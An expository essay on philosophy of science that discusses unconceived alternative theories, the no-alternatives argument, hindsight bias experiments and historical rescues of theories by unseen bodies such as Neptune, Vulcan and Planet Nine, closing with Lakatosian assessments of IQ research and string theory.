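According to an older argument, present theories are probably false because so many successful past theories were. One can reply that present theories are far more accurate. That reply doesn't work against Stanford, because his argument is about scientists' ability to imagine alternative theories, and it is hard to believe that physicists and biologists today are more imaginative than Newton or Darwin.

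### Darwin's theory of heredity

In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every cell of the body throws off tiny particles, which he called gemmules. He thought these circulate, multiply, collect in the reproductive cells and then direct the offspring's growth. This hypothesis, pangenesis, explained why children resemble their parents, why some animals regrow lost limbs, and how parents could pass on features they had acquired during their lives, as Darwin believed they did. In public he called it provisional, but his letters show that he was confident it was true.

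In pangenesis, a parent's body produces the features of the child's body through gemmules. According to modern genetics, the same inherited material shaped both a mother's eyes and her daughter's, and the mother's eyes contributed nothing to the daughter's. Darwin didn't think of this kind of explanation, and when his cousin Francis Galton proposed one, Darwin failed to see that it explained the facts as well as his own theory did. A scientist can therefore overlook a rival theory even after it has been published.

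Galton also tested pangenesis by transfusing blood between rabbits of different colours, and found no effect on their offspring. Darwin answered in 1871 that he had never said the gemmules travelled in the blood. Someone who assumed that gemmules existed and asked only how they travelled might have found this rescue reasonable, but the better explanation for Galton's result was that there were no gemmules.

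Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, agree that Darwin was overconfident but deny that other biologists were. The critic George Henry Lewes granted that pangenesis explained a great deal but objected that nobody had shown gemmules to exist, and the Italian botanist Federico Delpino made the same objection. Both wanted evidence, beyond the facts pangenesis was meant to explain, that gemmules were real and could produce the effects attributed to them. Novick and Scholl think a hypothesis without such evidence may be worth pursuing but does not yet deserve belief.

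By this standard, astronomers should have looked for both Neptune and Vulcan without believing in either until someone saw it. They would have accepted Neptune only a few weeks later than they did, but anyone who trusted Lescarbault's reported sighting of Vulcan would still have wrongly believed in it.

### The limits of elimination

Suppose an astronomer knows five explanations of an anomaly and gives each a probability of 18 per cent, leaving 10 per cent for explanations nobody has thought of. Observations then rule out four of the five. The probability of the fifth rises to 64 per cent, but the probability of an unknown explanation also rises, to 36 per cent. Ruling out the other four gives no information about which remaining possibility is right, so the ratio between them stays at 18 to 10.

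The result is worse if the surviving explanation was improbable to begin with. If it started at 2 per cent and the other four at 22 per cent each, it ends at 17 per cent, and the unknown explanations have 83 per cent. Newcomb was in roughly this position in 1895, when only a ring of planets outside Mercury's orbit fitted his figures and he still could not believe in it. Calling a rescue "the best available explanation" compares it only with the explanations people know about, and the best of these can be improbable.

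### Suspecting a rival and stating one

In 1859 any astronomer could suspect that Newton's law was slightly wrong, as Clairaut had a century earlier. But nobody could have stated general relativity, which Einstein built on his special theory of 1905 and on a geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann outlined in a lecture given in 1854 and published in 1868. The evidence available in 1859 would still have supported general relativity at least as well as it supported Newton's law, so this case fits Stanford's pattern.

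The suspicion that Newton's law is wrong somewhere is compatible with any motion of Mercury, so no observation can count as its success. General relativity makes definite predictions about Mercury and about starlight near the Sun, which astronomers could check. A rival theory's predictions can be confirmed only after someone has stated the theory. Hall's law gained some support this way, then lost it when it failed to match the Moon's motion.

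The suspicion that an unknown rival exists can still lower confidence in the accepted theory. Dorling's calculation gave unknown rivals some weight for this reason, although Hartmann points out that we know nothing about the content of an unstated theory and so have no particular probability to assign to it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks unstated rivals should not trouble us. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he asks critics to "give us a rival explanation" before he will consider whether it threatens his confidence. This is good advice about which theory to use, since an astronomer can't compute tables from a suspicion, but poor advice about how confident to be. In 1895 an astronomer could reasonably calculate with Newton's law and still think there was a fair chance that someone would have to correct it.

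Suspecting that a better theory was still undiscovered would not have been enough for astronomers to tell that Neptune was real and Vulcan wasn't. They proposed both planets to defend Newton's law of gravity, Neptune in 1846 and Vulcan in 1859, and general relativity was unknown both times.

### When the missing idea is an auxiliary hypothesis

Critics who reject a theory because every known auxiliary explanation has failed are also reasoning by elimination, and they can make the same mistake of overlooking an explanation nobody has thought of yet. Stas dismissed Prout's idea about atomic weights before anyone had thought of isotopes. In the late 1920s, Bohr was prepared to give up the conservation of energy before Pauli had thought of the neutrino.

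Scientists therefore have to divide the probability they set aside for unknown explanations between unknown theories and unknown auxiliaries. In the study of gravity, most of it belonged to the auxiliaries, if Smith is right that only one of the many discrepancies overturned Newton's law. In 19th-century heredity, the missing idea was a new theory. We have no reason to expect the same division in every field, so Stanford's argument doesn't by itself favour the critics of a rescue over its supporters.

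The problem is also less serious for some rescues than for others. Stanford thinks it is worst for things far beyond our senses. Novick and Scholl note that this remoteness is a matter of degree, since an amoeba is less remote than a quark. Once observers had watched Neptune move, they had little reason to worry about unknown explanations of Uranus's orbit. Seeliger never got that reassurance about his dust, because nobody could measure its mass.

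### Few cases and larger communities

Stanford's most detailed cases, the theories of Darwin, Galton and August Weismann, all come from one field in one century. His choice of cases also has a bias that is hard to avoid, because we know that scientists missed a theory only if someone found it later, and a field where there was nothing to find supplies no cases. His examples therefore show that the problem is real, but they can't show how common it is.

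*Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation* (Magnus 2009) defends the argument from unconceived alternatives against Anjan Chakravartty's charge that it is a red herring. Magnus thinks these alternatives explain why science falls short when it does. That is a good reason to study them, but it doesn't give us the missing frequency either.

Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber replied to Stanford in 2008 that a community can search better than any of its members. Even if today's scientists are no more imaginative than Darwin, there are far more of them and they share ideas faster. Stanford answers in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015) that modern institutions discourage unusual theories. Gentlemen of independent means could work on whatever they liked, but professional scientists depend on their colleagues' good opinion, and since the Second World War most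 have had to persuade a panel of colleagues before starting a project. Large laboratories also leave young researchers working on other people's ideas. Scientists under 40 won more than half of the competitive research awards from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, in 1980, but less than 17 per cent by 2003.

Stanford also cites an experiment in which reviewers rated invented studies of conventional treatments above equally strong studies of unorthodox ones. Faster communication may not help, because in Kevin Zollman's models of scientific communities it leads to agreement sooner but makes agreement on the wrong theory more likely. Stanford admits that these effects are hard to weigh against the advantages of size, but he concludes that scientists are now more likely to miss good theories than their predecessors were.

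His evidence supports a weaker conclusion. It shows, mostly in medicine, that money and approval tend to go to familiar ideas, but it doesn't measure how many new theories scientists think of. Thinking of a theory also costs much less money than testing one, and Einstein did it in 1905 while working at a patent office. *Two conceptions of the sources of conservatism in scientific research* (Bedessem 2019) suggests that some of the conservatism may be inherent in research itself. If so, scientists of independent means were probably subject to it too.

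### The no-alternatives argument

Some philosophers think that a long failure to find a rival is evidence that few rivals exist. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, give a probability model of this reasoning, which physicists have used to defend string theory. They ask whether the failure makes it more probable that the existing theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. They prove that it does under five assumptions:

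1. Once we know how many alternatives exist, learning that nobody has found one makes no further difference to whether the theory is adequate.
2. The number of alternatives is independent of how hard the problem is.
3. Having more alternatives never makes failure to find one more likely, and a harder problem never makes it less likely.
4. Having more alternatives never makes the existing theory more likely to be adequate.
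5. We are unsure how many alternatives there are, and for at least some of the numbers we consider possible, having more of them really does make both failure and adequacy less likely.

The proof works because a small number of alternatives makes it more probable both that scientists will fail to find one and that the theory is adequate, so observing that failure raises the probability that the theory is adequate. Theories count as different only if they make different predictions and solve the problem in different ways, so changing the value of one quantity doesn't create a new theory.

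The increase may be small, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a theory is equally likely to have no rivals or many, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. The theory has a 90 per cent chance of being adequate if it has no rivals and a 20 per cent chance if it has many, which makes 55 per cent overall. If there are many rivals, scientists fail to find one 10 per cent of the time when the problem is easy and 90 per cent of the time when it is hard. After they fail, the theory's probability of being adequate rises from 55 to 67 per cent, but the probability that the problem is hard rises from 50 to 63 per cent, a proportionally larger increase. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Newton's law is an example, since there was a rival to find throughout the 19th century, but finding it was extremely hard.

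Critics have challenged several parts of the model:

- Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, singles out the second assumption and proves a more general theorem. The assumption matters because a problem may be hard precisely when the data are too thin to exclude many theories. Failure would then suggest a hard problem, and a hard problem would suggest many rivals.
- A sceptic who is certain that every theory has infinitely many alternatives can reject the fifth assumption, and the argument then has no effect. It does work on someone who merely thinks this possible.
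- Tushar Menon objected that the argument makes a significant difference only with implausibly chosen starting probabilities. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that such probabilities are plausible in a successful field.
- van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, says that the proof begs the question against empiricists, because it can't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept that such evidence confirms theories.

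Dawid and colleagues suggest basing the starting probabilities on the record of similar theories. If those theories often predicted new observations correctly, there were probably few alternatives, since otherwise scientists would have been lucky to pick the right one. This method would have misled astronomers in 1859. Newton's theory had an excellent record, but mostly on observations where general relativity gives almost the same answers, so its successes were weak evidence against a rival that differed mainly near the Sun.

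Failure to find a rival theory is also weak evidence for the current one unless scientists have looked for rivals. Few astronomers looked for a new theory of gravity in the decades after 1859. If Stanford is right about modern funding, similar failures today are weaker evidence than the size of the scientific community suggests. Dellsén's *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?* discusses Stanford's claim that people who believe current theories have little reason to encourage radical alternatives. The no-alternatives argument gives them a reason, because failure to find an alternative supports their theories only if the search was serious.

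### Unknown alternatives and the four questions

Theories nobody has thought of matter most when judging whether a rescue is true. Until someone observes the cause it proposes, a rescue can be better than every known competitor and still be improbable, and nobody can say precisely how improbable.

Theories nobody has thought of yet hardly affect whether anyone can test a rescue, but they affect how much the test shows about the rescued theory. General relativity, which was unknown when Neptune was discovered, also implies that a planet in Neptune's position would disturb Uranus. Neptune's discovery therefore confirmed the rescue without showing that Newton's law was exactly right.

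A programme's standing against its rivals depends on which rivals people have thought of, though its record of successful and failed predictions does not. A poor programme can therefore stay in the lead for decades because nobody has thought of a better one.

The decision to continue is more robust. If finding Vulcan would have been worth fifty times the cost of the search, an astronomer who halved a 5 per cent estimate to allow for unknown explanations should still have looked for it. The possibility of unknown explanations is also a reason to put some effort into new ideas, and that reason gets stronger as the known explanations fail. By 1895 it was probably stronger than the case for another search near the Sun.

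## Hindsight bias and the choice of famous cases

Everyone who now argues that astronomers could have given Vulcan worse odds than Neptune knows that Neptune exists and Vulcan doesn't. This knowledge may make the right judgement look easier than it was, and it also affects which cases people discuss.

### Fischhoff's experiments

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the experiments that began most of the research on hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003), a reprint of that paper, describes how he gave Israeli students a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the start of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and listed four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups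 also read a sentence giving a different outcome as the true one, so three of the four were misinformed. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

Students who had not heard an outcome put the probability of a British victory at 34 per cent on average, while those who had heard that the British won put it at 57 per cent. Hearing that the Gurkhas won raised the average estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21 to 38 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in all of them students found an outcome more probable if they believed it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. Hearing an outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the effect was greater for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

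The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who thought the British had won rated this fact 5.8, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They still rated it 9.2 percentage points more likely than students who hadn't been told. In a third, he asked students who knew the outcome to guess the answers of students who didn't, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. A historian working out what astronomers expected in 1859 has much the same task as the students in the third experiment.

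People also misremember their own expectations. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Up to six months after the visits, the same people remembered their estimates for events they believed had happened as higher than they had been.

Hindsight may also have affected the record of Neptune's discovery. According to DIO, John Herschel spoke at a scientific meeting in Southampton shortly before the discovery. On 1 October 1846, the day after he heard the news, he wrote to a magazine that he had foretold another planet in that speech, saying astronomers could see it "as Columbus saw America from the shores of Spain". No newspaper had reported this striking line. A man from the audience then wrote to Herschel that he distinctly remembered the line, but he had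 already read Herschel's letter, so his memory is not independent evidence.

### Scientific results that seem obvious afterwards

In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff tested whether the results of experiments also look more predictable once people know them. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) summarises the design. Everyone read how an experiment worked. One group learned its result, while the other considered the same result only as a possibility. People who knew the result found it less surprising and thought a repeat of the experiment was more likely to produce it again.

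In one example, researchers injected a virgin rat with blood from a rat that had just given birth, to see whether the virgin rat would behave like a mother. A reader can easily think of reasons for either result, but one who already knows the result needs only a reason for that one.

Hindsight bias seems to be stronger when a finding comes with an explanation. In a 1995 study that Munnich and colleagues describe, people read about 12 studies of teaching methods, with either the true finding or its opposite. They rated a finding as more obvious when it was explained. Most accounts of Neptune's discovery also explain why the prediction worked, so their readers probably find the discovery more predictable than the bare facts would suggest.

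### How large the effect is

*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more probable. That is a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations between people who know the outcome and people who don't. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues estimated the difference at about 0.39. At a difference of 0.4, an average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 66 per cent of those who don't.

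Recent replications have given different results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) closely repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. They also repeated the first of Slovic and Fischhoff's experiments with 608 people. *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, gives the difference in that replication as 0.40.

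Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 Brazilians, after publishing their plan, and found no significant effect. When they pooled all their comparisons, the difference was only 0.12. The printed uncertainty range, from 0.07 to 0.37, is oddly lopsided and may contain a mistake. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists another failed replication, from 2024, but the result is worded so much like Seda's that it may come from the same data.

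More than a hundred earlier studies mostly found hindsight bias, and so did the largest recent replication, so one or two failures to find it are not enough reason to reject it. But Fischhoff's original groups had only about 20 people each, so his figures are rough. Whether the bias appears also depends on what researchers ask. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of their expectations shifted towards what had happened, yet they rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had beforehand.

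### What this means for someone who knows about Neptune

Suppose that a well-informed astronomer who did not know the outcomes would have given Neptune and Vulcan each a 40 per cent chance of existing. If learning the outcome doubles the odds assigned to it, as in Fischhoff's first experiment, the same astronomer would now give Neptune 57 per cent and Vulcan 25 per cent, a gap of 32 points between two proposals that deserved the same odds. The real effect on a reader could be larger or smaller, because the students judged short passages about unfamiliar events and most readers have known about Neptune since childhood.

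Hindsight also changes which facts seem relevant, and this is probably more of a problem for historians. Liais's denial that he saw anything cross the Sun looks decisive to someone who knows that Vulcan doesn't exist. If astronomers had later found the planet, historians would probably mention the denial only briefly, as the claim of an observer who had quarrelled with his old employer. Differences that someone pointed out at the time are safer to rely on. For example, Le Verrier himself worried in 1859 that observers should already have seen a large planet near the Sun.

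People can reasonably change their minds after learning an outcome. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four wars just like the one in Nepal, two of which the Gurkhas won. If they also win a fifth, the judge can reasonably put their chances above one half. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* set out to replicate a 2023 study that found hindsight bias in people whose estimates for new cases had also improved, so real learning and hindsight bias can occur together. Neptune's discovery was a good reason to trust Le Verrier's method more in 1859, but it was no reason to think that Airy should have trusted it more in 1845.

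### Countermeasures

Warning people about hindsight bias doesn't seem to help much. *I knew it all along* describes a 1977 study by Fischhoff in which the bias persisted even though he told people about it and asked them to avoid it.

Asking people to ignore the outcome has had mixed results. It barely helped in Fischhoff's second experiment, but it worked better in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*. There, people first judged an outcome with hindsight and then judged it again as if they didn't know it. Their average estimate fell from 59 to 49 per cent, a drop about as large as the usual bias. People may find the adjustment easier when they have already given their current view.

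The most promising way to reduce hindsight bias is to explain how things could have turned out differently. Doing so reduced the bias in Slovic and Fischhoff's work but didn't remove it. Munnich and colleagues asked all their participants, 112 online workers and 166 students, to do this and found little hindsight bias in either group. They suspect the exercise was the reason, but they can't be sure because they had no comparison group that skipped it.

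Trying too hard to imagine another outcome can backfire. In a 2002 experiment, people who listed two thoughts about how a war in Nepal could have ended differently found that outcome more likely, but people who had to list ten found it less likely, apparently because they struggled to think of so many. A historian of Neptune's discovery might therefore imagine just one or two plausible failures in detail. For example, two unknown planets, rather than one, might have caused Uranus to depart from its predicted orbit, in which case Galle would probably have found nothing where Le Verrier told him to look.

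Documents from before the outcome protect a historian better than any of these exercises, but someone still has to choose which ones to quote.

### Cases that drop out of the textbooks

Fischhoff's *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* describes stock market analysts who look for patterns that come before sudden price changes. Their charts showed one pattern before a fall and another before a rise, but the two were almost identical until the price moved.

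He also notes that people who look for a pattern pay most attention to cases where a sign and the expected outcome occurred together. To find out whether precise predictions make a rescue more likely to succeed, for example, one needs to know how many rescues succeeded and how many failed, both with precise predictions and without them. Neptune is one success with a precise prediction and Vulcan is one failure with a vague one, but these two cases alone don't show how many precise predictions failed.

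A rescue is more likely to get into a textbook if it ends dramatically. The story is dull if someone first sees a star's unseen companion after fifty years, when everyone already believes in it, or if astronomers gradually stop mentioning a proposed planet. Fischhoff thinks failure seems more common than it is because historians and journalists are attracted to disorder, but an interest in discoveries could make it seem rarer than it is. We don't know which effect is stronger for rescues of scientific theories.

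Scientists use the famous cases to think about current problems. In *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence*, Lahav and Massimi (2014) ask whether cosmologists should propose that the universe contains unseen things or change the theory of gravity. Their table of precedents includes three settled cases, Neptune, Mercury's orbit and the neutrino, and in two of them the answer was a new planet or particle. They don't treat this as a success rate, and it would be an unreliable one, because all three cases are famous for how they were resolved.

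### Pitt's dilemma

The philosopher Joseph Pitt argued in *The Dilemma of Case Studies* (2001) that historical cases give philosophers much less support than they think. The dilemma runs as follows:

1. A philosopher can start with a general claim and look for a case that illustrates it. But then the case may fit only because the philosopher chose it, or told it, to suit the claim.
2. A philosopher can start with a case and draw a general claim from it. But one case, or even three, is too few to generalise from.
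3. Either way, the case gives the general claim little support.

People who already believe in independent testability tend to pick Neptune as an example and tell the story around Galle's telescope. Without that belief, they could draw several lessons from the case, including that one should trust Le Verrier, which would have misled them badly about Mercury.

Pitt himself suggested following a scientific problem over a long period instead of studying isolated episodes. Richard Burian replied the same year that case studies needn't support universal claims about science. He argued that they can support narrower claims about how a particular field worked at a particular time, and can show where philosophers have misunderstood what scientists were doing. Hasok Chang argued in 2011 that philosophers should use a case to develop concepts, not as a sample from which to generalise. In his view,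 those concepts are valuable if they help us understand other episodes. Katherina Kinzel accepted in 2015 that philosophers' assumptions shape how they describe a case, but argued that the historical record can still count against some versions.

These replies are good for many purposes. A single case can refute a general rule, as Vulcan refutes the rule that a method that has just worked will work again. A case can also show that something is possible, such as a correct rescue that goes unconfirmed for centuries. But the replies don't help with questions of frequency, such as how often a certain kind of rescue succeeds. Answering those requires cases chosen by a criterion that doesn't depend on how they ended.

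### Six unseen bodies

One kind of rescue is narrow enough for such a list. Astronomers find that an object is not moving as predicted, and someone proposes an unseen body whose gravity would explain the motion. The list includes Neptune, Vulcan and at least four others.

In 1844 Bessel announced that the bright stars Sirius and Procyon deviated from the straight paths across the sky that they would follow if nothing pulled on them, and he proposed that each had a dark companion. The deviations were tiny, a few arcseconds for Sirius and about one for Procyon, but Bessel had nearly a century of measurements. By 1851 another German astronomer had calculated that Sirius and its companion orbit each other every 50 years. In January 1862 the American telescope maker Alvan Graham Clark was testing a new lens on Sirius when he noticed a faint star beside it, close to the direction that Truman Safford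 had calculated the year before. The companion is a white dwarf, about as heavy as the Sun but very dim. Nobody understood such stars until the 1920s, so Bessel was right that Sirius had a companion but could not have said what kind of object it was.

Procyon's companion took longer to find. Arthur Auwers calculated a 40-year orbit for the star in 1862, and Otto Struve reported seeing the companion in 1873. Observers with a larger telescope in Washington couldn't find it at the position he reported, and Struve eventually withdrew the claim. John Schaeberle saw the real companion from the Lick Observatory in 1896.

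Percival Lowell, who had built his own observatory in Arizona, tried to repeat Le Verrier's success. Accounting for Neptune's pull had removed nearly all the errors in Uranus's predicted positions, but a few arcseconds remained. In 1915 Lowell attributed them to a "Planet X" about seven times as heavy as the Earth and 43 times as far from the Sun. His calculation gave two possible positions on nearly opposite sides of the sky. He died the next year, and in February 1930 Clyde Tombaugh, who was continuing the search at Lowell's observatory, found Pluto about six degrees from one of the two positions.

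Many people took this as a triumph for Lowell, but there were immediate reasons for doubt. Pluto was much fainter than he had predicted and showed no disc. Ernest Brown, whose work on the Moon had ruled out Hall's law, argued in 1930 that the errors Lowell used were too small to reveal any planet. A random point along the planets' path has about a 7 per cent chance of falling within six degrees of one of two opposite positions, so the match was surprising but not astonishing. In 1978 astronomers discovered a moon of Pluto, which allowed them to calculate Pluto's mass. It was about 1/3,000 of the mass Lowell's Planet X needed. In 1993 Standish removed the anomaly by recalculating with a mass for Neptune from the Voyager 2 spacecraft, which was about half a per cent lower than the old figure.

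The last case is still open. In 2016 Konstantin Batygin and Michael Brown noted that six small bodies far beyond Neptune had elongated orbits that pointed roughly the same way. They put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.007 per cent and proposed that a planet of about ten Earth masses was responsible. By 2021 they preferred a planet of about six Earth masses, some 380 times as far from the Sun as Earth.

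The main objection to Planet Nine is that there may be nothing to explain. Telescopes look at some parts of the sky more than others, so they could find a cluster of orbits where none exists. In 2021 Kevin Napier and colleagues studied 14 distant bodies from three surveys, allowed for where each survey had looked, and found that the orbits were consistent with no clustering. Two bodies announced in 2025 also have orbits that don't line up with the others. Michael Brown and colleagues reported in 2024 that three searches had excluded 78 per cent of the possibilities for the planet's position and brightness. Someone who gave the planet a 50 per cent chance before these searches should have lowered it to 18 per cent, and someone who began at 80 per cent should have come down to 47. As of 2026, astronomers have neither found the planet nor ruled it out. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile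 should be able to check most of the remaining possibilities during its ten-year survey.

The table counts the time from the first detailed published proposal until someone saw the body or explained the anomaly without it.

| Proposed body | Anomaly | Prediction | Time to resolution | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune | Uranus two arcminutes from its predicted place | A position, a mass and an orbit | 4 months, 1846 | Found |
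| Companion of Sirius | Sirius strays by a few arcseconds | At first only a dark companion; later an orbit and a direction | 18 years, 1844–1862 | Found, by accident |
| Companion of Procyon | Procyon strays by about one arcsecond | At first only a dark companion; later a 40-year orbit | 52 years, 1844–1896 | Found |
| Vulcan | 38, later 43, arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit | A planet or ring, with no position | 56 years, 1859–1915 | Does not exist; the law of gravity changed |
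| Planet X | Uranus a few arcseconds from its predicted place | A mass, an orbit and two possible positions | 78 years, 1915–1993 | Does not exist; the anomaly was an error |
| Planet Nine | Distant orbits that seem to line up | A mass and an orbit, with no position along it | Open after 10 years | Unknown |

### The success rate and its limits

Three of the five settled proposals (60 per cent) succeeded, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent.

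The date of the count also matters. In 1931 most astronomers would have counted Pluto as a success for Lowell, which would have made the rate four out of five. Failures take longer to settle than successes. One good observation can confirm that a body exists, but a supporter can usually say that a missing body is fainter or farther away than expected. Counting only settled cases therefore tends to overestimate how often such proposals succeed, especially if many of the proposals are recent.

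The six are not a random sample either. Bessel proposed two of them in the same year and Le Verrier proposed two others, so they are not fully independent. They are also the cases astronomers still talk about. William Pickering, a contemporary of Lowell's, predicted several planets beyond Neptune that hardly anyone remembers, and adding them would lower the rate. In 1963 Peter van de Kamp announced that a planet was making Barnard's Star wobble. Ten years later other astronomers found no wobble, and a colleague of van de Kamp's traced the shifts in his photographs to work on the telescope's lens.

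Adding modern discoveries would have the opposite effect. Since 1995 astronomers have found more than a thousand planets around other stars by detecting the motion the planets cause in those stars. Counting them all would put the success rate well above 90 per cent. But nobody proposed these planets to save a theory in difficulty. The rate therefore depends heavily on which proposals count as the same kind of rescue, and the facts of astronomy don't settle which ones do.

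### Features that astronomers could have seen

The length of a search was not a useful guide to whether its object existed. By 1880 the search for Procyon's companion had lasted 36 years and the search for Vulcan 21, and each had produced at least one sighting that other observers could not confirm. A rule that dropped any proposal after 30 years would already have rejected the companion, which was real, but kept Vulcan for nine more years. The amount of unsearched space didn't separate the cases either, since Lowell still had plenty left to search.

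One difference does match the outcomes. For Neptune and the two companions, the anomaly changed over time in a way that let astronomers work out where the unseen body was. They could not get a position from Mercury's steady drift, and the errors Lowell used were too small to give a reliable one. This difference should matter because an orbiting body produces a particular pattern of speeding up and slowing down that few other causes would produce, whereas many causes could produce a steady drift.

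Astronomers could have noticed this feature before the outcomes were known, though for Sirius they needed the orbit calculated in 1851, and for Planet X they needed to discount Lowell's confidence in his calculation. But this feature was also chosen after the outcomes were known. An irrelevant feature shared by three of the five cases would match the three successes exactly one time in ten, and the chance of finding such a match rises as people try more features.

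The match fails for Barnard's Star. Van de Kamp calculated an orbit from a repeating wobble, so his planet had the feature, but it turned out not to exist. The obvious repair is to require that several observatories detect the anomaly independently. That would exclude his planet and keep Neptune and both companions, but it also changes a rule to save it from a counterexample. The requirement does have some independent support, because a fault in one telescope can't affect measurements from another.

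By this standard Planet Nine looks closer to Vulcan than to Neptune. The distant orbits suggest a path for the planet but not its position on that path, and astronomers still disagree about whether the orbits line up at all. That disagreement is the more serious problem, because it doesn't depend on a pattern drawn from five cases.

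## Verdicts philosophers have passed on live research programmes

Johansson and Matsubara (2009) point out in *String Theory and General Methodology* that historical examples of good scientific judgement persuade us mainly because the science succeeded. Hindsight can't affect a verdict published before the outcome, and since the 1970s several authors have published such verdicts, using Lakatos's criteria to judge research that was still going on.

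### Urbach on intelligence research

Urbach (1974), in *Progress and degeneration in the 'IQ debate' (I)*, compared two programmes that tried to explain why groups differ in average IQ, one by environment and the other by genes. He judged the environmental programme degenerating, at least relative to the hereditarian one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Lakatos encouraged the paper and actively collaborated on it, so the verdict is close to being his own. Tizard (1976), in *Progress and Degeneration in the ‘Iq Debate’*, replied in the same journal.

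Thirteen years after Urbach's paper, the political scientist James Flynn reported in *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* (1987) that scores had risen by between 5 and 25 points in a single generation. Genes could not explain the gains, because the higher scorers were the children or grandchildren of the lower scorers. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls Urbach's paper "something of an 'own goal'" for Lakatos's methodology.

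The gains, some as large as 15 points, were a surprise partly because a calculation made such large environmental effects look impossible. Psychologists scale IQ scores so that their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15 points. If genes account for 80 per cent of the variation within a generation and environments for 20 per cent, differences in environment have a standard deviation of √0.2 × 15, or about 6.7 points. To raise the average score by 15 points, the average environment would have to improve by 2.2 of these standard deviations, making it better than about 99 per cent of the previous generation's environments.

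The weak auxiliary hypothesis was probably that genes and environments act separately. Scientific American's *New Model Solves IQ Paradox* describes a model by Flynn and William Dickens meant to explain how IQ scores can be highly heritable and still rise too fast for genetic change to be the cause. In the model, a small genetic advantage leads people into environments that increase it. A child who learns slightly faster may get harder books and more encouragement, so a study of one generation counts some of the environment's effect as genetic. Flynn adds in *Beyond the Flynn Effect* that between generations environments change independently of genes, and their effects can build up.

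Someone who wanted to defend Urbach's verdict could make several replies:

- The verdict described the record in 1974, and Lakatos always allowed that a degenerating programme might recover.
- The environmental programme had not clearly predicted the gains. Flynn, in *Solving the IQ Puzzle*, calls the Dutch data that reached him in November 1984 a "bombshell".
- IQ scores are not the same as intelligence. In Cato Unbound's *Shattering Logic to Explain the Flynn Effect* (2007), the psychologist Linda Gottfredson writes that researchers don't take the scores at face value and are more interested in g, a general factor that underlies performance on many different tests.
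- Psychologists may have accepted the gains too readily, as Joseph Rodgers argued in 1998.

Later evidence counts against the last reply. Simply Psychology's *The Flynn Effect* describes a 2014 meta-analysis of many studies that supports the effect. The reply about g doesn't help Urbach much either, because he was writing about differences in tested intelligence. Flynn also found some of the largest gains on tests that psychologists had designed to reduce the influence of culture.

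The point about prediction is better, because if environmentalists did not expect the gains, they get little credit for them under Lakatos's original definition of novelty. They get more under Zahar's amendment, since nobody had devised the environmental programme to explain rising scores. Under either definition, the gains count against the hereditarian programme, because they showed that environments can produce differences as large as the ones it attributed to genes. The gains don't show what causes any particular difference between groups of the same generation.

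Urbach may have described the 1974 record correctly, but that record was incomplete for an avoidable reason. The Dutch data that reached Flynn in 1984 covered a whole generation, so much of the rise had probably happened before Urbach wrote. Psychologists could have discovered it by comparing old scores with newer ones. A programme can therefore look worse than it is because nobody has examined evidence that already exists.

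### String theory under several standards

String theory replaces point-like particles with tiny vibrating strings, whose different vibrations would appear to us as different particles. Physicists hope it will combine gravity and the other forces in one theory. It requires six more dimensions than the four we observe, and string theorists usually suppose the extra ones are curled up so small that we can't detect them.

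Johansson and Matsubara judged string theory by the standards of several schools of philosophy of science. An early logical positivist, who thought unverifiable statements were meaningless, would have dismissed it. A follower of Popper could accept it as a legitimate project that had not yet produced a testable theory. It looked like normal science as Kuhn described it, except that it had come to dominate its field before making any successful predictions.

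Lakatos's criteria were less favourable to string theory. String theorists had hoped to derive the constants of nature, which physicists now have to measure and insert into their theories by hand. Instead they found perhaps 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions, with different values for the constants. Some then proposed that all these solutions describe real universes, and that we naturally find ourselves in one where life is possible.

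Johansson and Matsubara take the hard core to be that the basic objects are extended, that quantum mechanics holds, and that nature has supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry between the two basic classes of particle. Nothing in this core suggests many universes, so they treat the proposal that many exist as a reaction to a failed derivation, and call the programme "degenerative".

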